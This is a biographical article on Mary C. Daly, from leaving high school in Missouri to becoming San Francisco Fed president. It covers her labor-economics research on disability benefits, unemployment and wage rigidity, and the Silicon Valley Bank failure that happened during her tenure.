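# Mary C. Daly: from leaving high school to president of the San Francisco Fed

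## From leaving high school to a doctorate in economics

Mary C. Daly is an American labor economist who studies wages, employment and how people move in and out of work. She has been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco since October 2018, a role in which she helps set US interest rates. She left high school in Missouri at 15, earned an equivalency diploma, started college with one semester's tuition paid by someone else, and completed a doctorate in economics at Syracuse University in 1994.

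### The Federal Reserve in brief

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States. It consists of a seven-member Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The San Francisco Fed covers nine western states, Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Congress has given the Federal Reserve a "dual mandate" to pursue maximum employment and stable prices through monetary policy.

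The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which holds eight scheduled meetings a year, decides on interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, twelve people vote: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who serve one-year terms in rotation. San Francisco shares one of those four seats with Minneapolis and Kansas City, so its president votes one year in three. Daly voted in 2024 and votes next in 2027. The rotation has not changed since 1942. Former Fed economist Ann Owen told Marketplace (2019) that without it the regional presidents would dominate the committee. Presidents without a vote still attend and join the discussion. "We are rotating on votes, but we're always participating," Daly said in an interview in the San Francisco Fed's *What really shapes our economic future with Federal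 Reserve's Mary C. Daly*.

### Leaving school, and the GED

Daly grew up in Ballwin, a suburb of St. Louis, where her father was a postman and her mother was a homemaker. When she was 15, her father lost his job, both parents fell ill and the household broke up, as she told Solman, a correspondent for the *PBS NewsHour*, in 2018. She left school and moved in with another family, who charged her $5 a month so she could feel she was paying her way. She later said she had done well in school and loved it, though CNN's *From working at a doughnut shop to the Federal Reserve* also reports that she found high school "distant and uninteresting."

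She supported herself with part-time work, at various times driving a doughnut delivery truck, working in a deli, selling lingerie, stocking shelves at Target and mowing lawns. "My aspirations at that time were to get a better department at Target," she told Bloomberg. In the longer term, she planned to drive a bus. She had seen a billboard advertising good wages, health benefits and a union, according to Hinchliffe and Abrams's *San Francisco Fed President Mary Daly's unlikely rise from high school drop-out* (2024).

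Her former guidance counselor then telephoned a friend, Betsy Bane, a psychologist in her mid-thirties, and asked her to meet Daly. They met in Bane's car in a McDonald's parking lot. Bane did not try to talk Daly out of driving a bus. In a 2023 commencement speech at the University of Southern California, *How public service helped a high school dropout become head*, Daly recalled that Bane saw she would need a GED to do it. Bane also brought her a new book every week, sometimes art, history or poetry, and always biographies.

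The GED is a set of tests in high school subjects. Someone who passes them all receives a credential equivalent to a high school diploma, which many employers and colleges require. Daly "blew the top off of the GED without too much preparation," Bane told Bloomberg.

Bane next suggested one semester of college. Daly told Solman that she had never heard of college. The people she knew finished high school and went to work, perhaps for the post office or on the assembly line at McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker. She also had no money for tuition, so Bane wrote a check for $216, which covered a full semester at the University of Missouri's St. Louis campus. Daly named that campus in her 2023 speech, and Bloomberg's account matches, although Hinchliffe and Abrams describe her first college as a community college.

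### From psychology to economics

Daly started out in psychology, Bane's own field. She was working while she studied, and halfway through her first semester she was failing two classes. Accounts of how she recovered differ slightly, though they may well both be true. She told CNN that she had been too ashamed to ask for help until she finally went to the campus learning center. According to Bloomberg, an academic counselor saw her struggling and moved her into a tutoring position under work-study, a scheme of part-time jobs for students. She learned how to study by teaching other students, and went on to the university's Kansas City campus full-time.

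Kansas City was not easy at first either, and a couple there took her into their home when she was homesick. But she remembered the teaching warmly. In UMKC's alumni interview *Mary Daly (B.A. '85)*, she described arriving as "a kid with a GED" and finding professors who worked to make her a scholar.

By then Daly had begun to think psychology was a mistake. She liked the research but was less good at working with people one on one, which she blamed on her own impatience. She changed direction through a course called The History of Social Science, taught by Frank "Gene" Wagner. Wagner was a University of Missouri professor with a 1967 doctorate in economics from the Maxwell School, Syracuse University's school of public affairs. He passed on advice from one of his own mentors, which Daly repeated in the Maxwell School's *Mary Daly's Crooked Path* (2020): the mind is like a big open room,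 and one should fill it with whatever keeps one curious. She signed up for more courses like Wagner's, including one on the history of economic thought.

It mattered to her that she had learned to treat economics as a kind of detective work, asking why people behave as they do and what incentives they face, before anyone taught her supply and demand. She also came to see economics as a way to affect public policy. To explain why she chose labor economics in particular, she has pointed to Ballwin. She told Bloomberg that people there had so little to spare that everything depended on whether a job fell through, and she wanted to understand how some rose from that position while others fell.

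Daly's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives the dates of her degrees. She nearly failed her first semester but graduated from Kansas City as a Chancellor's Scholar in 1985, with a BA in economics and philosophy. She received a master's degree in economics from the University of Illinois in 1987. Her path was indirect, since her first jobs after college were at a theatre and a dance company. She then went to Syracuse with Wagner's encouragement and received her PhD in 1994 for a dissertation on the economic well-being of men with disabilities.

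At Syracuse, Daly worked in the Maxwell School's Center for Policy Research. She has said she learned there that she did her best work with other people, that the best researchers wanted to make lives better, and that influence got more done than power. She picked up much of this in the break room, where professors and graduate students from every discipline ate lunch around a table near the refrigerator and the copy machine and argued without much regard for rank. She thought she had probably learned more in that room than anywhere else in the school. Her CV supports at least the remark about collaboration, since all but three of its more than forty articles and book chapters have co-authors.

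Daly held a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institute on Aging, a federal research agency, staying at Syracuse for 1994–95 and moving to Northwestern University for 1995–96. The Maxwell School's profile places both years at Northwestern, but her CV lists the two appointments separately and is more reliable. In 1996 she joined the San Francisco Fed as an economist.

### A mentor, talent and the odds

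For years, Daly has attributed this path mainly to her mentor, Betsy Bane. People who introduce her often recount the sequence from GED to PhD to CEO, then ask whether she was exceptional or had foreseen it all. "The answer is simple: not at all," said Daly (2019) in *Bloom Where You're Planted*, her commencement speech at Syracuse. She told the Maxwell School that her troubles at 15 were ordinary and that the remarkable part was finding a mentor. In the 2023 speech she said more directly, "And the reason was Betsy." She also credits others. When the Kansas City campus gave her an award for "defying the odds," she invited Bane to what she called a dinner of gratitude, along with her undergraduate economics professor, the couple who had taken her in and many others.

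Bane, however, told Bloomberg that Daly was "bright, bright, bright, and curious," and that it would have been a waste for her not to get a degree. If so, Bane kept pushing her partly because she saw that talent, and it is hard to tell from Daly's life alone how much the talent and the help each contributed.

Daly went much further in education than most GED holders. In *High School Equivalency Credentialing and Post-Secondary Success*, Heller (2025) cites a national survey that began in 1979 with people aged 14 to 22, Daly's age group. By 2006, when they were in their forties, nearly half of the GED holders among them had enrolled in college, but only 6 percent had a bachelor's degree, or about one in eight of those who had enrolled.

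Researchers disagree about why so few GED holders finish college. Heckman, Humphries and Mader argue in *The GED* that the test establishes scholastic aptitude, but that people who pass it tend to fall short in persistence, motivation and reliability. Their claim is about averages, and it fits Daly poorly. Heller studied whether the credential itself helps people through college. He compared recent test-takers who had just reached the pass mark in a subject with those who had just missed it, since the two groups should differ in little else. The results were inconclusive. Higher scorers did finish college more often, as did people who took the test to continue their education. A policy brief that draws on this work, CEEP's *High School Equivalency as a Postsecondary Pathway* (2026), attributes success mainly to academic readiness, motivation and support in the move to college. Daly appears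 to have had all three, and she gives nearly all the credit to the support.

Daly later estimated the financial value of a college degree. In the San Francisco Fed's *Is It Still Worth Going to College?* (2014), she and Leila Bengali, a research associate at the Bank, used a survey that has followed Americans since 1968. They compared people whose education ended with a four-year degree with people who had only a high school diploma. In 2011 the college graduates earned an average of about $20,050 a year more, or 61 percent. The gap was narrowest in 1980, around the time Daly reached college age, when it was still about $15,750, or 43 percent.

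Daly and Bengali weighed these gains against four years of tuition and the wages a student gives up by not working. They also discounted future earnings by 6.67 percent a year, because a dollar received later is worth less than a dollar today. At tuition of about $20,000 a year, the average graduate recovers the cost by age 40. They then assumed that the yearly earnings gap stays at $28,650, its level 20 years after high school, until retirement at 67, which gives the graduate about $830,800 more. That figure is $28,650 multiplied by 29 years, without discounting. Discounted at the same 6.67 percent back to age 18, it comes to roughly $100,000, which is still a good return.

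Daly and Bengali acknowledged that some of the gap could reflect other differences between people with and without degrees. Their finding that the value of a degree was not declining may also be out of date, because Bengali and three others published a follow-up in 2023 titled *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*.

The estimate also describes people who graduate, which makes it harder to apply to someone in Daly's position at 16. Workers with some college but no four-year degree earned a much smaller premium, and most GED holders of her generation who enrolled in college did not end up with a bachelor's degree. Daly and Bengali concluded that making college more accessible would be time and money well spent. The GED figures suggest that helping students stay in college may matter at least as much as access. The tutoring job may have helped Daly as much as the $216 did.

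## Research on disability, unemployment and frozen wages

Daly's dissertation on men with disabilities began a line of research that lasted three decades. She did much of it with Richard Burkhauser, an economist at Cornell University. According to Daly's CV, their first joint article, which compared Germans and Americans with disabilities, dates from 1993. They were still publishing together on disability policy in 2023. After the recession of 2007–09 she also turned to unemployment and wages. One paper from those years, on why employers freeze wages when they would rather cut them, drew wide attention inside the Federal Reserve.

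### Disability benefits and work

The United States has two federal programs for people with disabilities that keep them from working. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays workers according to their past earnings and draws on a payroll tax. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays poor adults and children with disabilities out of general revenue. In *The Declining Work and Welfare of People with Disabilities*, Burkhauser and Daly (2011) argue that both programs had come to discourage work.

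In 1981, 7.3 percent of Americans aged 25 to 59 reported a health condition that limited their work. About 35 percent of that group had worked in the previous year, and 32.6 percent received SSDI or SSI. By 2010 the share with such a condition had risen only slightly, to 7.8 percent, but only 22.6 percent of them had worked and 51.4 percent received benefits. Worsening health could hardly explain these changes, so Burkhauser and Daly blamed the programs' rules and the way officials applied them.

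In *A Proposal for Fundamental Change in Social Security Disability Insurance*, his testimony to Congress, Burkhauser (2012) explains that Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1984. Applicants could now qualify on a combination of conditions, even if no single one was severe enough, and examiners could count pain and symptoms of mental illness. Examiners therefore had to make more subjective judgments. Burkhauser cites a study by Maestas, Mullen and Strand, which found that for 23 percent of applicants in 2005 the outcome depended on whether they drew a strict or a lenient examiner. Some beneficiaries could have worked, since applicants who drew a strict examiner later had employment rates about 20 percentage points higher than similar applicants who received benefits.

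The main reform in the book is "experience rating" of the SSDI payroll tax. A firm whose workers join the program at an above-average rate would pay a higher tax, and a firm with a below-average rate would pay less. States already finance workers' compensation this way. The change would give employers a financial reason to adapt the job or pay for rehabilitation when a worker falls ill. Burkhauser and Daly would also transfer SSI to the states. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they expected states to spend more on keeping people in work, as many had done for single mothers after the welfare reform of 1996.

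Daly took the case to a House subcommittee in *Reforming Social Security Disability Insurance* (2013), with evidence from the Netherlands and Sweden. Dutch firms must pay the first two years of a worker's disability benefits, and then a tax that rises with the number of their workers who move onto long-term benefits. The share of Dutch workers on disability benefits fell significantly, and Daly said that other benefit programs had not grown to offset the fall. In 2008 Sweden began to assess people's capacity for work 3, 6 and 12 months after they fell ill, and to offer rehabilitation early. New claimants went back to work sooner. Most people already on the sickness program did not return to work, and moved to other public assistance when their benefits ran out. Daly concluded that it is much easier to keep people from joining the rolls than to get them off.

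It is harder to say how much of the US growth was due to program rules. Burkhauser told Congress in September 2012 that aging, health and women's entry into the workforce explained at most a quarter of it. Nine months later, Daly testified that outside factors left about two-thirds of the growth unexplained, though a footnote to her testimony lowered that share to one-half after a further adjustment for women. *Disability Insurance in the Netherlands*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, attributes the growth primarily to demographic change. The conclusions differ partly because the Center counts people on the program, so population growth matters a great deal, while Daly measured recipients as a share of the working-age population.

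The Center's more serious objection is to the reform itself, which makes employers pay when a worker becomes disabled. That gives them a reason to help the worker stay, but also a reason not to hire anyone who seems likely to fall ill. About half of disabled people in the Netherlands had jobs in 2000. By 2014 only one in three worked 12 hours a week or more. Their unemployment rate rose from about 5 percent in 2001 to 16 percent in 2013, while the rate for everyone else rose from 3.5 to 7.6 percent. Firms also hired more people on temporary contracts, which exempted the firms from these costs. The Center concedes that there is no direct proof of a link, and the Dutch economy was weak by 2013. Still, Daly judged the reform mainly by the number of people on benefits, although she and Burkhauser had set out to get more disabled people into work. She did cite research showing that more sick workers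 were returning to their jobs, but that could be true even if disabled people without a job found it harder to get one.

Congress never adopted experience rating for SSDI. Both economists had cited projections that the program would be insolvent by 2016, and Congress shifted some payroll tax revenue to it in 2015. New awards, relative to the number of insured workers, had already peaked in 2010 and fell to a record low in 2022, partly because of the pandemic, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Disability Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). The agency's actuaries attribute the decline to low unemployment, better access to health care, the changing nature of work and employers' greater willingness to accommodate. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees project in their *2026 Message to the Public* (2026) that the disability fund can pay full benefits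 through at least 2100. The program's finances recovered without the fundamental reform that Burkhauser had called necessary. The decline is consistent with the other part of the argument, that many people with disabilities will work if there are jobs they can do.

### Did the natural rate of unemployment rise?

Unemployment stayed high long after the 2007–09 recession ended, and economists disagreed about why. One possibility was a rise in the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation. If laid-off construction workers lacked the skills for the available jobs, for example, low interest rates could do little to help them find work. In *A Search and Matching Approach to Labor Markets* (2012), Daly, Bart Hobijn, Ayşegül Şahin and Robert Valletta tried to measure how much the natural rate had changed.

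They started from the Beveridge curve, the relation between job vacancies and unemployment. After the recession, unemployment was higher than before at the same level of vacancies, which suggests that employers and job seekers were having more trouble finding each other. But the shift in the curve overstates the rise in the natural rate. When many people are looking for work, employers can fill vacancies faster, so they post more of them. Daly and her co-authors called this relation the job creation curve. The natural rate lies where the two curves cross, and that point moves less than the Beveridge curve does.

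Their preferred estimate was a rise of about one percentage point, from roughly 5 to roughly 6 percent. They examined three causes: a mismatch between workers and jobs, extended unemployment benefits, and uncertainty about the economy. They judged that only a small part of the rise would last. Unemployment was still above 8 percent at the time, so most of the excess came from weak demand, which monetary policy can address.

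### Frozen wages

Lower unemployment normally goes with faster wage growth, a relation known as the wage Phillips curve. The recession raised the unemployment rate by 5.6 percentage points, yet wage growth slowed only modestly, and it kept slowing as unemployment came down. Daly and Hobijn (2013), in *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidities Bend the Phillips Curve*, explained both developments with downward nominal wage rigidity, the tendency of money wages to stay frozen when employers would otherwise cut them. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* published the paper in 2014.

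Their evidence comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks people about their pay twice, 12 months apart. In 2006 about 12 percent of workers reported exactly the same wage as a year earlier, and in 2011 about 16 percent did. The share who took a pay cut hardly changed, despite the worst recession in decades. Fewer workers got raises, and the raises were smaller. The share with frozen wages also lags behind unemployment, staying high well after unemployment begins to fall.

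Daly and Hobijn then plotted wage growth against the gap between unemployment and its natural rate for 1986 to 2012. In normal times the points follow the usual downward slope. Around each of the three recessions in that period, they trace a clockwise loop in which unemployment rises while wage growth holds up, then both fall together. A. W. Phillips had seen a similar bend in British data in 1958 and suspected that workers' resistance to pay cuts caused it. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow replied in 1960 that a rising natural rate could produce the same bend, and most economists later sided with them. The one-point rise in the natural rate that Daly estimated in 2012, most of it temporary, leaves much of the pattern after 2007 unexplained.

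### How the model works

To see whether rigidity alone could produce such loops, Daly and Hobijn built a model economy. Each worker sets a wage, and firms buy less of that worker's labor the higher the wage is. How much a worker dislikes working changes at random every quarter, so the wage the worker wants changes too. But each quarter, a random 90 percent of workers can raise but not lower their money wage.

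Inflation gradually frees those who get stuck. A frozen money wage buys less every year that prices rise, and productivity growth makes the same wage cheaper for the employer relative to what the worker produces. If *w* is a wage measured relative to prices and productivity, the share of workers at or below *w* in quarter *t* is

Gₜ(w) = Fₜ(w) × [(1 − λ) + λ × Gₜ₋₁(w(1 + π)(1 + g))]

Here Fₜ(w) is the share of workers who would choose a wage of *w* or less if they were free to, λ is the share who cannot lower their pay, π is inflation and g is productivity growth. The last term is the share whose old wage has already eroded to *w* or below. Higher inflation brings that term closer to one, and once it reaches one the rigidity no longer matters. Economists call this effect "greasing the wheels" of the labor market.

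Suppose an employer wants to cut a worker's real wage by 5 percent but can only freeze the nominal wage. The freeze has to last about 2.6 years at 2 percent inflation, or about 1.3 years at 4 percent. Until then, the employer pays the worker more than it wants to and hires less.

The rigidity also affects workers who are free to set any wage they like. A worker who takes a big raise today is more likely to be stuck with too high a wage next year, and so has reason to ask for less. A rule that only blocks pay cuts therefore makes raises smaller too, as in the survey.

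When demand falls in a recession, inflation falls too, and more workers are stuck at wages above what they would now choose. Because those wages cannot adjust, unemployment rises more than it would if pay were flexible. The wage cuts that did not happen remain "pent up." They happen slowly during the recovery, as inflation erodes the real value of frozen wages and firms hold down raises. Labor becomes cheaper in real terms and hiring picks up, so unemployment falls while wage growth stays low.

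### What the simulations showed

Daly and Hobijn chose settings for their model that give 5 percent unemployment at 2 percent inflation. In a normal quarter, 57 percent of the simulated workers keep their wage from the previous quarter. Only 37 percent get a raise of 0.25 percent or more, compared with 56 percent when wages are flexible. Over a year, though, only 5.6 percent have a frozen wage, less than half the share in the 2006 survey, so Daly and Hobijn regarded their settings as conservative.

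They next simulated a large fall in demand caused by households putting off spending. Unemployment rose by 2.7 percentage points and wage growth fell by 2.5. The share of frozen wages rose and stayed high after unemployment had begun to fall. The wage Phillips curve bent as it does in the US data, and it bent more when wages were more rigid. A deeper recession lengthened the period in which unemployment fell without any pickup in wages. So did a simultaneous slump in productivity growth, which leaves firms less room to adjust wages without cutting them.

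The results for inflation were more mixed. In the long run, a higher inflation target means lower unemployment. In one version of the model, raising the target from zero to 10 percent lowers the natural rate by about three points, with more of the reduction at the low end of that range. But a higher target barely changed the economy's response to a recession. Unemployment rose by 2.5 points instead of 2.7, wage growth fell by 6.5 points, and the economy recovered at nearly the same speed. Daly and Hobijn found this surprising. The example of the single employer, who waits half as long at 4 percent inflation, therefore does not carry over to the whole economy. One reason may be that inflation drops much further after the shock, so frozen wages erode more slowly than the target would suggest.

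Daly and Hobijn acknowledged that the model needs an implausibly large shock to move unemployment very much, and that it reproduces the shape of the US pattern but not its size. The model shows that rigidity is enough to produce the loops, but does not establish that rigidity actually caused them.

### How the argument has held up

Daly, Hobijn and Ni (2013) predicted in *The Path of Wage Growth and Unemployment*, a shorter article for general readers, that pent-up wage cuts would probably hold down wage growth long after unemployment returned to more normal levels. By March 2015 unemployment had fallen to 5.5 percent from a peak of 10, but wages were still growing only about 2 percent a year, according to *Normalizing Monetary Policy* (Yellen 2015), a speech Janet Yellen gave in San Francisco while chair of the Federal Reserve. Bloomberg reported that when someone at the event asked what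 research she had been thinking about, she cited Daly and Hobijn's paper. Her prepared text does not mention the paper, but in it she warns of a curved relation in which high unemployment pulls inflation down only a little while a tight labor market pushes it up sharply. The prediction had come true so far, but that is weak evidence for the theory. Yellen pointed to global competition, technological change and trends in unionization as other possible influences on real wages.

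The best-known challenge came from two other Federal Reserve economists, Peneva and Rudd (2015), in *The Passthrough of Labor Costs to Price Inflation*. Using a statistical model that lets the relation between labor costs and prices change over time, they found little evidence that changes in labor costs had materially affected US inflation in recent years. Bloomberg described this as a finding that employers had been less reluctant to cut wages than Daly and Hobijn implied. In their own summary, Peneva and Rudd instead doubt that wage rigidity can explain the recent behavior of inflation.

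That is a problem for one part of the model, because Daly and Hobijn assumed that firms set prices equal to the cost of labor, so wage growth and inflation move together unless productivity changes. If labor costs barely affect prices, the model is a poor guide to inflation. The survey data on frozen wages and the loops in wage growth do not depend on this assumption. Bidder (2015), a colleague at Daly's Reserve Bank, similarly concluded in *Are Wages Useful in Forecasting Price Inflation?* that wages add little to inflation forecasts based on other indicators. However, Karabarbounis (2023), in *How Much Do Labor Costs Affect Prices in Recessions and in Expansions?*, suggested that the link between labor costs and prices may have regained its strength in the inflation that followed the pandemic.

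The survey data contain errors because people misremember or round what they earn, and Daly and Hobijn had to divide salaried workers' weekly pay by reported hours. These errors can make pay appear cut or frozen when it wasn't. Schaefer and Singleton (2022), in *The Extent of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, used employers' payroll records, which are more reliable. The records covered more than a decade of pay in Great Britain for employees who stayed in the same job. Basic hourly pay changed much less often than economists had thought, particularly in small firms. Firms also held down raises when inflation was low, which is the less obvious of the model's predictions. The evidence is British, but it supports Daly and Hobijn's account of how wages behave.

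Interest in a curved wage Phillips curve also continued after the slow recovery that revived the idea. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2024), in *Heterogeneous Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, built a model in which wage rigidity varies across kinds of labor. Their curve is fairly flat when inflation is low and steep when it is high, and it fits US wages and unemployment over the past 40 years well. Like Daly and Hobijn, they attribute the curve to rigid wages, but their model links wage growth and unemployment at the same moment, whereas Daly and Hobijn were mainly interested in the path an economy takes after a recession. The good fit does not rule out other causes or show how much of a rise in wages ends up in prices.

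### Who gains from a strong economy

If the curve is flat at low inflation, unemployment can fall a long way before wages rise quickly. Daly, Stephanie Aaronson, William Wascher and David Wilcox later studied who benefits when unemployment falls. Their paper, *Okun Revisited* (2019), is named after Arthur Okun, an economist who argued in the 1970s that a "high-pressure" economy helps workers move into better jobs.

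Earlier research had shown that disadvantaged groups lose more in recessions and gain more in recoveries. When the unemployment rate of white Americans rises by one percentage point, the rates for Black and Hispanic Americans rise by well over a point on average. Daly and her co-authors asked whether the gains grow once the labor market is strong. They found suggestive evidence that the gains do grow for some disadvantaged groups, and preliminary evidence that they partly persist for Black Americans and for women. The evidence of persistence matters more for policy, because gains that disappear in the next recession are a weaker reason to let an expansion continue.

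## Promotion, selection as president and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Daly did most of this research while rising through the research department of the San Francisco Fed. Her CV lists seven posts there before the presidency. She joined as an economist in 1996 and became head of microeconomics in 2004, associate director of research in 2011 and director of the department in 2017.

### From single workers to the national economy

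Central bank economists mostly study inflation, growth and unemployment across the whole country, while Daly specialized in individual people and companies. According to Bloomberg, she was unsure at first where her expertise belonged. She helped start a conference series on how research on individuals and companies, covering subjects from pay changes to households' expectations of inflation, could inform national policy.

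Janet Yellen, also a labor economist, became president of the San Francisco Fed in 2004, the year Daly took charge of microeconomics. The Bank's economists briefed Yellen before each FOMC meeting, and she asked them to add an update on the national labor market. Daly had been pressing her department to make more use of microeconomics, and she said Yellen "just opened the floodgates." Daly now regularly advised Yellen on national questions.

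The briefings also changed how Daly worked. "I learned to do macroeconomics and labor economics simultaneously," she said (Appelbaum, 2018, *She Dropped Out of High School*). She learned this by answering Yellen's questions and seeing how Yellen thought about a problem.

The combination helped with her later work on frozen wages, which used individual workers' pay to address a national question. John Williams, who led the San Francisco Fed from 2011, told Bloomberg that Daly was good at identifying which questions policymakers needed answered and tackling them in time.

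### The 2018 search

Williams left in June 2018 to run the New York Fed. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Member banks in the district elect three Class A directors to represent them and three Class B directors to represent the public, and the Board of Governors appoints three Class C directors, who also represent the public. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Mary C. Daly Appointed New Bank President* (2018), only Class B and C directors, who have no ties to regulated banks, may take part in choosing a president. This rule keeps bankers from helping to pick the head of the institution that supervises them.

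Four of the eligible directors formed a search committee on May 16, chaired by Alex Mehran, a California property developer. According to the San Francisco Fed's timeline of the search, the committee hired a recruitment firm and wrote to 4,000 labor, business, academic and community organizations asking for advice and names. It contacted 283 people and interviewed 12 of them over two days in August, then held a final round. Daly, its preferred candidate, met the other eligible directors and the Board of Governors. The directors chose her on a Wednesday in September and the governors approved the choice a day later, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco Fed picks Mary Daly as president*. She took office on October 1.

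At the time of the search, left-leaning activists and some academics were criticizing Reserve Banks for choosing their leaders in private. Fox Business reported that the Banks had responded by publishing timetables and the qualities they wanted. But that spring the New York Fed had considered a diverse field and then picked Williams, a white man from inside the Federal Reserve, which disappointed some local elected officials.

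Daly's selection partly answered this criticism. She became the third woman among the twelve presidents and the first lesbian in a Fed policymaking post, according to Saphir (2018, *Mary Daly, labor expert, picked to run San Francisco Fed*). She had also spoken of a "diversity crisis" in economics and at the Fed, and Appelbaum credits her with a successful push to balance the hiring of male and female research assistants. In an interview that April, she said diversity also meant "making sure our people don't all come from Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley."

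To those who had complained about insiders, the result looked much like New York's. Only about 23 of the 283 people contacted (8 percent) already worked in the Federal Reserve System, and the directors chose one of them, Daly, who had been there for 22 years. The consultation may even have helped her, because the committee then rewrote the job description to stress leadership, community engagement and significant experience of monetary policy, which few people outside central banks have. The San Francisco Fed reported that a third of the 283 were women and a third came from minority backgrounds, but it gave no such figures for the 12 it interviewed, so it is hard to tell how diverse the final field was.

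### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), based in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, explains how the bank failed. While interest rates were low, SVB put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because newer bonds paid more.

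A bank can wait out such losses by holding its bonds until they mature, but only if depositors don't withdraw too much of their money first. By the end of 2022, SVB's paper losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15.2 billion, almost as much as its equity capital of $15.5 billion. About 94 percent of its deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

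On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion for March 10, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. It was then the second-largest bank failure in US history. In May, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that the failure had cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

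### Who supervised the bank

The San Francisco Fed shared supervision of SVB with the Board of Governors in Washington and the state regulator. The Board writes the regulations and designs the supervision programs, but delegates the examination and rating of most banks to the Reserve Banks. San Francisco's staff examined SVB, told it what to fix and assigned its ratings, often jointly with the state.

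In practice the division was less clear, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change a rating, but its supervisors usually sought agreement from Board staff first. Once a bank had more than $100 billion in assets, as SVB did by 2021, any enforcement action needed the Board's approval. San Francisco also needed the Board's approval to add staff.

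Shortly before Daly took office, Appelbaum noted that she would not be directly involved in overseeing Wells Fargo, the biggest bank in her region, because Washington ran the supervision of the very largest banks. SVB was in a lower tier, for which her Reserve Bank had more responsibility.

### What the reviews found about the institutions

Michael Barr, the Board's vice chair for supervision, led the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023. It attributed the failure first to SVB's directors and managers. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and were too slow to make it fix the problems they did identify. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors did not downgrade it until August 2022, and they spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement that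 SVB never received.

The review also blamed the Board. After Congress loosened the law in 2018, the Board raised the threshold for its stricter supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer scrutiny of SVB by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank kept growing.

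The inspector general's report, published that September, reached three main conclusions. Supervision did not adapt as SVB grew, the Board and San Francisco handled its move into the stricter program badly, and examiners should have looked much harder at the risk from rising interest rates. The report also shows how decisions passed between the two institutions:

- **Staffing.** In March 2021 San Francisco asked for 12 more people to supervise SVB. The Board approved six in May and six in June, but the team was not complete until August 2022.
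- **Ratings.** In autumn 2021 San Francisco's examiners proposed a lower rating for SVB's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. The Board's supervision division, a committee from across the Federal Reserve and the SVB team itself postponed the ratings by six months to collect more evidence. Examiners had given SVB the top liquidity rating that May.
- **Interest rates.** In June 2022 the Board's surveillance staff warned about unrealized losses on bonds and singled out SVB. The San Francisco team did not shift its attention to them. It scheduled a review of SVB's interest rate risk for May 2023, two months after the bank turned out to have failed.

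The staffing delay was largely due to Board approval and slow recruitment, and the postponed rating was a joint decision. The San Francisco Fed was more directly responsible for the missed warning on interest rates. However, the inspector general addressed all seven recommendations to the Board's supervision division, which has the power to change the program.

Every year the Board's staff also grade each Reserve Bank's supervision and send the results to its president. From 2019 to 2022 they graded San Francisco's programs for banks of SVB's size "Strong" or "Effective," according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision. In 2022 they praised the SVB team for "superior ability." Daly therefore had official reassurance that the work was going well. But the same Board staff took part in decisions about ratings, so they were partly grading their own work. This arrangement may lead Reserve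 Bank staff to defer to the Board, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

### A banker on the board

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until his bank failed. Senator Bernie Sanders said most Americans would be shocked that Becker could help direct the institution that regulated SVB. Federal Reserve policy bars directors from supervisory matters and from confidential information about them, and Becker, as a banker, had no vote on who became the San Francisco Fed's president. The inspector general interviewed 25 officials and staff and heard of no case in which Becker's seat had influenced supervision.

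It still concluded that his presence created the appearance of a conflict of interest. While planning SVB's 2022 downgrade, senior officials in San Francisco and Washington considered removing him. They decided against it because his departure might have revealed confidential information and signaled to the market that SVB was in trouble. American Banker reported that the inspector general urged a ban on sitting bank executives as directors, but the report itself suggests only that the Board encourage member banks to consider retired executives more often.

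### How much of it was Daly's responsibility

Criticism of Daly began within days of the failure and came from both parties. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), its senior Republican told her that her Reserve Bank had failed to supervise SVB properly despite obvious risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said on television that she had no confidence in Daly. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee asked for internal records, including Daly's calendar. In April the House Oversight Committee (2023) opened an inquiry into the San Francisco Fed's role and asked her for documents. Another Senate Commerce Committee (2023) letter to Daly cited her remarks, made days before the collapse, about the Reserve Banks' duty to be transparent.

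Most of these complaints were about the San Francisco Fed, but Bloomberg's *San Francisco Fed's Daly Stays Mum While Criticism Mounts Over SVB Oversight* (2023) reported a more personal one. Anonymous people close to the situation said the culture under Daly had at times emphasized relationships among staff over hiring people with strong backgrounds in oversight, and that turnover among supervisors had risen as a result. The inspector general's report does not repeat this claim. It says the examiners who supervised SVB before 2021 lacked experience with large, complex banks, but does not trace this to Daly.

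Mehran, the former chair who had led the search that hired Daly, defended her two weeks after the collapse. He told Saphir (2023), in *SF Fed bank's Daly not responsible for SVB failure*, that enforcing the rules was a job for regulators in Washington, not a Reserve Bank president. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, called her an outstanding public servant but said the Fed had to take the review's findings seriously and might need to make changes.

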